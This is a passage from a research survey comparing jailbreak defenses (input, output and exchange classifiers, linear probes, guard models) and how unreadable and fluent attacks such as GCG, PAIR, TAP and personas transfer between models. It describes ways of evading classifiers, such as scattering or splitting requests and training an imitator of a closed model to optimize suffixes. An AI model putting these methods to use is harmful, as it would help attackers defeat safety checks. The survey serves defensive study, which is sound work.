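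A later version used smaller classifiers and a broader list of permitted content. It reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks related to chemical weapons from 86% to below 5%. These attacks included techniques absent from the training data, but they were a fixed set, whereas the human testers of the prototype could adjust to its responses. The later version also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

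### Reading the prompt and answer together

In further testing for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in the separate classifiers. An attacker could scatter a request through harmless text so that the input classifier missed it, or have the model word its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. Their successor system uses an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt.

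An exchange classifier takes about 50% more compute to run than the separate classifiers. To reduce this, the team added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the larger one. A false alarm from the smaller classifier then uses some extra compute but does not block the user.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses activations that the protected model computes anyway. If **h**<sub>*t*</sub> is the list of activations at token *t*, the probe's score is

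$$z_t=\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_t+b,$$

where training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. During training, the team averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. On a 27-billion-parameter model, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also reads the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them works well because they tend to make different mistakes.

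The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Relative computing cost | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
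| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and no attack produced answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. However, experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

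The savings in computation are clearer than the gain in robustness. At the rate found for the separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would have produced about four serious vulnerabilities, so finding only one could partly be luck. The test questions, rewards and protected models also changed between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

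Neither paper gives separate success rates for unreadable and fluent prompts. Sharma and colleagues say that their output classifier reduces the threat from GCG, but they give no figure. The bounty participants had only black-box access, so they could not use gradients to search for strings that fooled the classifiers. The results are therefore better evidence about attacks by people and attacker models than about white-box optimization.

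### Disguised and unreadable prompts at the input

Wang and colleagues report separate results for each attack. They tested four open classifiers on prompts built from 100 harmful requests, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the target. WildGuard labels both prompts and answers, and GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Prompt Guard, a small Meta model, checks for signs of an attack rather than harmful topics. The table shows the share of prompts that each classifier missed.

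| Attack | Llama Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner | Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39% | 2% | 0% | 8% |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | 48% | 2% | 1% | 42% |
| TAP | 46% | 6% | 7% | 94% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 68% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| DrAttack | 84% | 50% | 36% | 94% |

Of these attacks, only GCG uses unreadable text. It was the easiest for Llama Guard to catch, perhaps because it leaves the harmful request in plain language. But the better classifiers, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, caught nearly all the fluent prompts from TAP and from LLM-Fuzzer, which modifies human-written templates. They had much more trouble with DrAttack, which breaks a request into less suspicious parts. Detection seems to depend more on how well a prompt hides its purpose than on how naturally it reads.

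Prompt Guard shows the risk of relying on signs of an attack. It caught every LLM-Fuzzer prompt and most GCG prompts but missed nearly all TAP prompts, which have no fixed form. In tests by Xin and colleagues, it flagged most attacks but also every harmless request.

In this comparison, the classifiers faced an easier test from GCG than from TAP and LLM-Fuzzer. GCG optimized its strings only against Llama 3, while the other two revised their prompts with the defense in place. An attacker with a classifier's weights can optimize an unreadable string against the classifier itself. Claudini's agents did this with algorithms that got more harmful requests past GPT-OSS-Safeguard than any earlier method they were compared with. The low miss rates for GCG therefore apply only to attackers who do not optimize against the classifier.

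Ordinary, irrelevant text can also change a classifier's verdict, although optimization can find much more effective strings. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) examines retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system adds documents to a prompt to help the model answer. Adding such documents changed 10.9% of verdicts on prompts and 8.4% of verdicts on answers.

Rewording a prompt to evade one part of a defense can expose it to another. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested synonym changes that made jailbreaks less similar to a library of known attacks. More of the reworded jailbreaks got past the library check, yet the whole system's detection rate rose. The changes were optimized only against the library, so this result is little evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker who can test prompts on all of it.

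### What the output check adds

A jailbreak has to get past the input check, make the model produce a harmful answer, and get that answer past the output check:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{input passes})\times P(\text{harmful answer}\mid\text{input passes})\times P(\text{output passes}\mid\text{harmful answer}).$$

If the output classifier receives only the answer, the prompt's style can affect the last factor only by changing the answer. If an unreadable prompt and a fluent one produce the same answer, the classifier gives the same result.

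Suppose an input classifier misses 10% of unreadable prompts and 40% of fluent ones, and the model answers half of those that get through. The success rates are then 5% and 20%. If an output classifier misses 2% of the harmful answers, the rates fall to 0.1% and 0.4%. Fluent prompts still succeed four times as often, but the gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 0.3.

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each check on a sample of prompts from their red-teaming program. The prompts succeeded 14% of the time with safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 14% rate was low partly because testers had often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers.

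Xin and colleagues show that the prompt's style can carry over to the answer. They recorded Llama Guard's verdicts on both the prompts and the answers for attacks on Mistral-7B, an open model with weak safety training. PRS is the random search that combines an unreadable suffix with a readable template.

| Attack | Success without a classifier | Flagged at input | Flagged at output | Missed at both |
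|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 99% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | 98% | 67% | 81% | 13% |
| PAIR | 94% | 87% | 76% | 9% |
| TAP | 98% | 87% | 69% | 8% |
| DrAttack | 67% | 58% | 31% | 26% |

A judge counted 98% of TAP's answers as harmful, but Llama Guard flagged only 69%, so the two disagreed on at least 29% of the requests. The judge may have counted harmless answers as harmful, or TAP's scenarios may have led the model to write stories and indirect answers whose harmful content Llama Guard did not detect. Both usually classified PRS's answers as harmful. Llama Guard also flagged every PRS prompt, but it may have been detecting the readable template rather than the unreadable suffix.

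Llama Guard's input and output checks also missed many of the same attacks. If their misses had been independent, about 6% of AutoDAN attacks would have escaped both checks, but 13% did. Multiplying the two miss rates therefore overestimates the protection from checking twice with the same model.

A weak output classifier may add little protection. On Llama 3, Wang and colleagues found that checking answers with Llama Guard reduced GCG's success rate only from 13% to 9%, and LLM-Fuzzer's from 49% to 39%. With WildGuard, GCG's rate fell to 5% and LLM-Fuzzer's to 9%.

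Checking a model's answer also takes time, because the model must write it first. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check likely answers before the main model writes one. A very small model writes 20 draft answers, and Llama Guard 2 classifies each one together with the prompt. The system blocks the prompt if more than 15% of the drafts are unsafe. Compared with checking the prompt alone, this reduced missed attacks by an average of 57% for GCG but only 8% for AutoDAN. Detection took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, whereas generating and checking a full answer took more than five minutes in the slowest case. Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%.

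Drafts may help more with GCG because they contain harmful content without the unreadable suffix. However, Llama Guard 2 still receives the prompt alongside each draft, and Anthropic's exchange classifier also receives the prompt with the output. The prompt makes a disguised answer easier to recognize, but an adversarial string in it can also influence the verdict. An output-only classifier avoids this unless the attacker can get the model to repeat the string in its answer. Anthropic's red-teaming results favored the exchange classifier, but the tests did not include white-box attacks on the classifier.

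### Detection inside the model

Optimized prompts can be harder to detect from a model's internals than from their text. GradSafe, an open detector, pairs each prompt with a short agreeing reply and computes the gradient for the parts of the model most tied to safety. It then measures how closely this gradient matches the typical pattern for harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found that GradSafe missed 77% of GCG prompts, 58% of TAP prompts and 4% of AutoDAN prompts.

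On Mistral-7B, GradSafe flagged 75% of PRS prompts and 91% of PAIR prompts, but only 9% of DrAttack prompts. GCG and PRS search for text that makes the model more likely to agree, which may weaken the signal GradSafe uses. AutoDAN has a similar objective but succeeded on only 2% of requests to Llama 3, so it may have changed that likelihood less.

Results differ for other internal signals. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that GCG suffixes may still strongly activate a model's internal refusal signal, while PAIR often activates it only partially. A probe that measures this signal might catch GCG more easily than PAIR. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots the activations that seven kinds of jailbreak produced in Llama 3.1. The attacks occupied different regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts. The plots show only three dimensions of a much larger space, but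 they suggest why a detector trained on one kind of attack might miss another.

Internal detection can also fail when an attack develops over a conversation. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) extended GradSafe to several messages. They measured the probability that a random attack would score higher than a random harmless conversation, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For human-written attacks, the probability was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were synthetic but 0.76 when they came from real users. The alarm threshold chosen on synthetic conversations flagged more than 90% of the real harmless ones. For successful attacks from Crescendo, which begins with innocent questions and gradually escalates, the probability for single messages was 0.50. Anthropic's probes may do better because they also monitor the answer, which this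 detector does not.

### When the output check is not enough

An attacker can write a prompt that makes the answer hard to read. Fluent text is better suited to this because it can explain a code or a set of substitute words. A standard GCG suffix only makes a plain opening line more likely, although an attacker could combine it with readable instructions. Output classifiers can recognize some encodings, such as Base64, without the prompt, but an exchange classifier has a clear advantage when substitutions make sense only with the prompt.

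Disguise can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

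Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts poses a different problem, because each answer may be acceptable on its own. ActorAttack asks a series of related questions in one conversation. When checking inputs, Llama Guard missed 97% of ActorAttack's attempts, WildGuard missed 76% and GuardReasoner missed 74%. X-Teaming, which uses several AI agents to plan and revise a conversation, succeeded 91% of the time without a classifier and at least as often when any of the three checked the output. Criminals can also split a task across separate accounts, and even a classifier that reads whole conversations cannot connect those requests.

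Content classifiers can still detect some multi-turn attacks. In tests by Xin and colleagues, Llama Guard flagged 96% of Crescendo attacks on GPT-4 Turbo at the input, perhaps because Crescendo eventually asks for something openly harmful. A series of requests that never becomes openly harmful gives the classifier less to detect.

Dual-use requests are hard to classify because the same answer can serve legitimate research or help someone cause harm. In Anthropic's first red-teaming program, one of the two main successful strategies was to reword a weapons question as an innocent scientific one. Sharma and colleagues argue that many of the resulting answers were less useful than their scores suggested. Stricter rules would block more of these answers, but also more legitimate science. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers already increased refusals more for chemistry questions than for ordinary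 traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate classifiers did.

A prompt's style can be evidence of an attack even when its content is not. An unreadable suffix after an innocent-looking chemistry question is a reason to suspect an attack, even if the answer would be acceptable in a textbook. A classifier has no such clue when the whole prompt is in ordinary language.

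## Which prompts work on models they were not built for

Filters and classifiers matter only to an attacker who already has a prompt that works on the model they protect. An attacker without access to that model's weights cannot run GCG on it and has to use a prompt developed on another model.

### What an attacker can reuse

An attacker can reuse earlier work against a new model in three ways. They can send a finished prompt unchanged, which is the only one of the three that strictly counts as transfer. They can write a new prompt around a strategy that has worked before, such as role-play or an appeal to authority. They can also rerun a method, starting the whole search again with the new model as the target.

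An attacker using GCG without the target's weights can only try a finished prompt from another model, because they cannot rerun the search and the gibberish contains no idea that a person could restate. PAIR and TAP need only the target's answers, so attackers can rerun them on a closed model and may never need a prompt to transfer. Poor transfer is therefore a much bigger obstacle for attackers who rely on gradients. Claudini's algorithms carried over to a larger model, but they had to be rerun with that model's weights.

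Studies also count transfer in different ways. Some report the share of all prompts that succeed on the target. Others consider only prompts that worked on the source model, the one the attacker built them on:

$$\text{transfer rate}=\frac{\text{prompts that succeed on both source and target}}{\text{prompts that succeed on the source}}.$$

If 40 of 100 suffixes work on the source model and 8 of those 40 also work on the target model, the transfer rate is 8% of all suffixes but 20% of those that work on the source model.

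An attacker with many suffixes can succeed even if each one rarely works. SALSA had a 45% success rate on GPT-4o with 100 tries per request. If tries were independent and equally likely to work, that would require only a 0.6% chance of success per try.

### The 2023 claim and its retest

Zou and colleagues tried to make GCG suffixes transfer by optimizing each one on several open models at once. They reported that the suffixes also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models. Many researchers concluded that GCG suffixes transfer widely, which would mean anyone with modest computing power could use small open models to attack nearly every chatbot.

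Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested this on 13 open models. They used the same three groups of source models as Zou and colleagues, drawn from the Vicuna and Guanaco families, and optimized three suffixes on each group. They measured success as the gain over sending the request with no suffix:

$$\Delta\text{ASR}=\max(0,\;\text{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{without suffix}}).$$

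If a model answers 30% of plain requests and 35% of requests with a suffix, the suffix raises the success rate by five percentage points. Reporting only the 35% would make the suffix look much more effective. Counting negative changes as zero makes the attack look slightly more effective than it is.

The suffixes transferred to some models, including MPT-7B-Chat and Koala-7B. On six others, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, the average gain was close to zero for every group of source models. Developers had trained these six for safety, but not the remaining seven, with preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one version of it.

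Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the original experiment under its original settings, which included using a judge that looks for refusal phrases and reporting only the best of three suffixes. They got success rates similar to those from 2023 on Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT. They found no transfer to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, for which the original study had not reported a transfer result. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4, which OpenAI might have changed in the meantime. The original measurements seem to have been sound, but the open models tested were unusually easy targets.

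Suffixes built on the resistant models transferred no better. Those built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not work reliably on the 13-billion-parameter version, or vice versa, partly because many barely worked even on the model they were built on. When Meade and colleagues optimized suffixes directly on the larger Llama 2, the average gain on that model was only four points.

Preference optimization may not fully explain the resistance. Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with it and found that model as easy to jailbreak as a version trained only on example answers. They suggest that the amount of training data or the model's size may also matter.

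Testing suffixes only in their original position can understate how well they transfer. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) tried GCG strings both before and after the request. Allowing either position increased transfer by up to 49% for some pairs of models, with large increases among DeepSeek, Mistral and Vicuna models. Some of that increase comes from making two attempts instead of one.

### Fluent prompts that transferred and fluent prompts that did not

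Fluency alone did not make adversarial prompts transfer. Meade and colleagues tested two fluent attacks, BEAST and the genetic version of AutoDAN, with prompts built on Vicuna models. Both transferred inconsistently and did particularly badly on the models with preference training. This suggests that gibberish is not the reason for GCG's poor transfer.

Lin and colleagues got better results with PAIR. They built GCG and PAIR prompts on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and tried them on six other models. The table gives the share of 520 requests that the target did not refuse and the average harmfulness of the answers, which GPT-3.5 rated from 1 to 5.

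| Target model | GCG, not refused | PAIR, not refused | GCG, harmfulness | PAIR, harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 13B | 1.4% | 56.2% | 1.05 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.7% | 67.3% | 1.05 | 2.42 |
| Vicuna, 13B | 92.3% | 79.6% | 3.23 | 1.89 |
| Mistral, 7B | 96.1% | 81.8% | 3.24 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 85.6% | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 72.1% | 1.53 | 1.77 |

PAIR's results varied much less from model to model than GCG's. GCG almost never worked on the two Llama models but worked nearly every time on Vicuna and Mistral, much as Meade and colleagues' results would suggest. PAIR's low harmfulness scores show that many answers to its prompts avoided refusal phrases without giving much harmful content.

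The choice of requests also made a large difference. On a second set of 100 requests, GCG's success rate on GPT-4 was 87%, up from 27% on the first set and close to PAIR's 91%. On o1-preview, GCG succeeded 72% of the time and PAIR 54%. The targets may have answered many of these requests without any attack, and the comparison, unlike that of Meade and colleagues, does not subtract the success rate of plain requests. PAIR's advantage is therefore clear on the Llama models but uncertain on OpenAI's.

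Automated search can also produce fluent prompts that transfer. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) used a genetic algorithm to develop descriptions of characters for a model to adopt. A persona developed on GPT-4o-mini reduced refusals by 70% on GPT-4o and by 50% on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, compared with the same attacks without the persona. Adding the personas to the persuasion prompts of Zeng and colleagues raised success rates by 10% to 30% across models. The 70% and 50% figures measure refusals, so they probably overstate how much harmful help the attacks obtained.

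How an attacker finds a prompt may matter more for transfer than how the prompt reads. GCG, AutoDAN and BEAST all select text by how likely it makes the source model to begin its response with a fixed line, whereas PAIR judges complete answers and the persona search worked on closed models. A prompt chosen for its effect on one model's exact probabilities may depend on details that other models do not share. However, these studies used different targets and judges, and none isolated the effect of the selection method.

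### Overfitting to the source model

Lin and colleagues give a similar explanation, arguing that attacks overfit, meaning that a long optimized sequence comes to depend on the source model's particular weights. They repeated their measurement of how much each part of a bomb-making prompt affected how the model interpreted the prompt's intent, with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the target.

| Share of the total effect | On the source | On the target |
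|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 63% | 35% |
| Two most harmful words, GCG prompt | 15% | 26% |
| Text added by PAIR | 67% | 43% |
| Two most harmful words, PAIR prompt | 21% | 36% |

The added text distracted the larger model less from the harmful words, and in this example the effect shrank about as much for PAIR as for GCG. Over the full set of requests, the total change between the two models was 28% smaller for PAIR than for GCG. That difference is modest compared with the gap between their success rates on the Llama models. Either the measure misses much of what makes PAIR prompts transfer, or a small difference in the measure can determine whether a model refuses.

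If overfitting is the problem, an attack that depends less on the source model's details should transfer better. Lin and colleagues tested this with Perceived-importance Flatten (PiF), which replaces harmless words in the request, without adding text, so that the source model's interpretation of the intent depends less on the harmful words. PiF also does not optimize for a fixed answer. The source model can be BERT, a 2018 language model that cannot hold a conversation. PiF avoided refusal on at least 93% of requests to each of the six target models. On GPT-4, its success rate was 97.7% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 63.6% when GPT-4 also had to judge the answer harmful.

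Other teams report gains from the same general idea. *Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (2026) guides the search by changes in the model's output probabilities instead of distances between its internal numbers, because different models learn similar patterns of language. This raised the success rate on other models by 14.9 points. ATLA, which Wang and Qi (2025) introduced in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, changes GCG's loss to concentrate on the answer tokens that the model finds least likely. If *L<sub>i</sub>* is the loss on token *i* and α a constant, that token's weight is

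$$w_i=\frac{e^{L_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\alpha}}.$$

The highest weights mostly go to formatting words, such as those that begin a numbered list, and these words are similar for every request. Wang and Qi report that the resulting suffixes transfer to new requests and models better than GCG's do. An attacker can therefore improve transfer without making a prompt readable.

More optimization on a single request does not necessarily make a suffix more general. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, took GCG suffixes optimized for one request on Mistral-7B and added them to unrelated requests. The suffixes worked 51.3% of the time, and high-loss suffixes did about as well as low-loss ones. An attacker might stop the search early and use the saved computation to produce more suffixes. This test covered transfer between requests on one fairly vulnerable model, and the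 result may not hold for transfer between models.

### Strong prompts and similar models

In the largest study of transfer, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) used a fixed collection of attacks instead of building new ones. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts. They sent each prompt ten times to each of 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. A judge scored every answer from 0 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 1 (full harmful help).

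From these scores they calculated two numbers for each prompt and model. A prompt's strength is its average score over the ten answers, and its success is its highest score:

$$\text{strength}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}J_j,\qquad \text{success}=\max_j J_j.$$

A prompt that gets one full answer and nine refusals has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. Angell and colleagues asked whether a prompt's strength on one model predicts its success on another.

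They also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 others with the most similar activations in each model. If *G* and *G*′ are the sets of neighboring pairs in the two models, their similarity is

$$\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}.$$

If the models share 60 of their 100 neighbors for every prompt, there are 140 distinct neighbors in total, and the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43.

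A prompt's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, but no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbors in 100 to about 59. Prompts that were strong on the imitating model then succeeded more often on the original. The original had not changed, so the imitator had become a better predictor of which prompts would work on it. GCG suffixes optimized on the imitator also transferred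 better than those optimized on the same model before imitation training.

An attacker could use this against a closed model by collecting harmless answers from it, training an open model on them and running GCG on the trained model. A content classifier would have nothing to flag until the attacker sent the finished prompt. But the experiment used only open models as targets, and it is uncertain how closely a small model could imitate a much larger commercial one.

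Vicuna's imitation of ChatGPT may also help explain the 2023 results. Its developers trained it on conversations people shared from ChatGPT, so suffixes built on Vicuna may have worked unusually well against GPT-3.5.

How well similarity predicts transfer depends on whether the models belong to the same family. Wertheizer and colleagues compared models with a related measure, based on which harmful prompts each model represents as alike. Within a family, more similar models had much more GCG transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but between families the correlation was −0.34. The two studies may be compatible if most of the highly similar pairs in Angell and colleagues' data came from the same family. Between families, differences in safety training could easily outweigh the effect of similarity.

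Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of a suffix's strength. They made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four small models, 100 for every one of 100 requests. They then used the refusal direction **v**, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If **a** is the activation for a request alone and **a**′ the activation for the request with a suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is

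$$\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{a}'\cdot\mathbf{v}.$$

Suffixes with a larger push were more likely to transfer. Requests that activated the refusal direction only weakly were also easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between the request a suffix was built for and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others.

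Suffixes built for Llama 3.2, the harder of the two models to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than suffixes built for Qwen did on Llama. A suffix that overcomes strong refusal training probably pushes a weaker model further from refusal than it needs to. Ball and colleagues studied only GCG, but the definition of the push doesn't require a suffix to be unreadable, so a fluent prompt that moved the model equally far from refusal might transfer just as well.

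### The target's own resistance

In Wertheizer and colleagues' tests, the success of transferred GCG prompts depended heavily on the target model. They collected 100 prompts from each of 20 source models and sent all of them to five targets. About 36% of the transferred prompts worked on Mistral-7B, compared with between 0% and 6% on each of Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen1.5 and Phi-3.

The four resistant models were nearly as resistant to suffixes optimized directly on them, which worked on only 1% to 5% of requests. This was partly because the attack was weak. In a separate test with a different implementation of GCG, the team's defense lowered the success rate on Vicuna by 32 percentage points, so the undefended rate must have been at least 32%. Stronger suffixes might also have transferred more often.

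Measured transfer also depends on how answers are scored. Lin and colleagues reported a 92.3% success rate for transferred GCG suffixes on a larger Vicuna model, while Wertheizer and colleagues found about 6% on the smaller one. The two studies used different source models, but they also scored answers differently. Lin and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, whereas Wertheizer and colleagues first discarded answers that were gibberish or merely repeated the suffix. A suffix that confuses a model can therefore score much higher under the first rule than under the second.

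AnchorRep, the defense that gives the paper its name, trains a model to represent harmful prompts differently from another model. It reduced transfer to at most 1.1% on all five targets. But when TAP was rerun on the defended models, its success rate fell only from 50% to 42% on Llama 3 and did not fall on Mistral, although PAIR's fell by 50 points on Llama 3. A defense that blocks finished suffixes may do little against an attacker who can run a new search on the defended model.

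### Role-play compared with ciphers

A later version of Angell and colleagues' paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, compares kinds of jailbreak strategy, which the first version did not. It reports that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than those that use ciphers. Its explanation is that different models represent natural language in similar ways, whereas ciphers depend on quirks of particular models.

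This is the most direct evidence that natural prompts transfer better, but it comes from a qualitative analysis. Differences in the models' abilities could explain part of the gap more simply. A cipher works only if the target model can decode it, while nearly every chat model can play a character. The 20 models ranged from very small to fairly large, so many probably could not decode the harder ciphers. The gap might be smaller among models that can all decode a given cipher.

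Ciphers are also a poor stand-in for GCG suffixes, because a person can explain a cipher and apply it to any request. An attacker can therefore reuse a cipher as a strategy, which is impossible with an optimized suffix.

### Evidence from frontier models

The most recent direct test of whether GCG prompts transfer to leading commercial models concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) attacked AI agents that handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and team messages. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an email. A program checked this instead of a judge model.

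The GCG strings were optimized on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the selected cases had worked there at least some of the time. Some strings were optimized for a single task, and others, called universal strings, for many tasks at once. The table shows how often the strings worked.

| Target model | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
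| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

The strings kept much of their effect within the Qwen family, even on a model nearly 60 times as large. They almost always failed on models outside the family, though Gemini was a partial exception. On Qwen3-32B, the universal strings kept 76% of their success rate, while the single-task strings kept 40%. This fits the overfitting account, since a string that has to work on many tasks can depend less on the details of any one task.

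Hofer and colleagues reran TAP with GPT-5 as the target rather than testing whether its fluent injections transfer between models. Single-task attacks succeeded 4.5% of the time and universal ones 4.7%. But over four separate searches, with each resulting injection tried six times, universal TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks. When GPT-5-mini wrote the universal attacks instead of GPT-5, their success rate fell from 4.7% to 0.4%.

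The same experiments give some evidence on whether strategies transfer. Injections that claimed authority, such as fake system alerts, often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt, but GPT-5 mostly ignored them and continued with the user's task. The injections that succeeded on GPT-5 worked with the user's task instead of trying to override it. A readable strategy can therefore fail on a stronger model too, but an attacker model that gets feedback on the failure can try another approach.

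Human attackers seem to face similar limits. Hofer and colleagues cite a recent large red-teaming competition, which found that models from every family remained vulnerable to injected instructions, but that attacks did not transfer easily between open and frontier models. Both the competition's findings and their own results concern prompt injection, and persuading an agent to send an email may be easier or harder than getting a model to answer a dangerous question.

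Most of the evidence on jailbreaks comes from smaller open models. Meade and colleagues measured near-zero transfer on models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the refusal-direction results come from models in the same range. The evidence linking similarity to transfer comes from models with at most 70 billion. The evidence that fluent jailbreaks transfer to commercial models comes mainly from GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview, all released by 2024, and it relies largely on counting refusals. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models. The failure of reused GCG strings on leading models is therefore better established than the success of reused fluent prompts. An attacker with a capable attacker model may not need to reuse either kind of prompt.

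## Whether robustness to one kind predicts robustness to the other

If models that resist one kind of prompt tend to resist the other, a developer who tests a model only with fluent prompts could reasonably hope that the result also covers unreadable ones. A developer may also hope that training a model against one kind protects it against the other. That requires separate evidence, because a pattern across existing models doesn't show how training would change any one of them.

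An invented example shows the difference. Suppose four models have the following attack success rates.

| Model | Unreadable prompts | Fluent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 50% |
| C | 40% | 35% |
| D | 20% | 15% |

The models rank in the same order for both kinds of prompt, and on each model, fluent prompts succeed at close to 0.9 times the rate of unreadable prompts, minus 2.5 percentage points. If A's developer trained it against unreadable prompts and their success rate fell to 5%, this pattern would predict a 2% success rate for fluent prompts. But if the training taught A to resist little besides unreadable prompts, the rate for fluent prompts might be 55%.

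Rank correlation measures how far two rankings of *n* models agree. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, it equals

$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It was 1 before the training. Afterwards, model A was the most robust of the four to unreadable prompts and the least robust to fluent ones, a difference of three places. The other models' ranks each differed by one place, and the correlation fell to −0.2.

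The original agreement between the two rates could have come from general safety training, which tends to lower both. Training against one kind of prompt won't necessarily lower the rate for the other.

### What plain requests predict

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt et al., 2025) ran six attacks on 33 open models with 300 harmful requests. GCG and AmpleGCG produced unreadable prompts, while BEAST produced fairly readable suffixes. The fluent prompts came from PAIR, the genetic version of AutoDAN and a set of human-written templates. The attacks produced 727 prompts per request, or more than 7 million attempts in total. A request counted as a success if any of its 727 prompts got an answer that two classifiers both marked as harmful.

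The team checked whether a quick test could predict the result of this slow one. The simplest quick test sent each harmful request once, in its original wording. Across six model families, the success rate of these plain requests had a rank correlation of 0.94 with that of the six attacks combined. The correlation was 0.79 for a quick test that wrote the beginning of the model's answer, and 0.90 for one that directly altered the numbers that represent the prompt. The full set of attacks took about 29 minutes per request on an Nvidia H100 chip, and the plain request took about a second.

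The success rate of plain requests predicted how the models ranked by risk, but not how high each model's risk was. Plain requests usually succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models where the combined attacks almost always succeeded. Predicting the ranking took at least 50 requests, because a robust model may answer none of a smaller set.

The 0.94 correlation suggests that a shared factor makes some models harder to jailbreak than others by many methods. But it doesn't measure whether models that resist unreadable prompts also resist fluent ones. If unreadable prompts succeed on 90% of requests to one model and fluent prompts on 10%, and these rates are reversed for a second model, both models have a combined rate of at least 90%, even though a defense that suits one could be nearly useless for the other.

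### How the two kinds rank the same models

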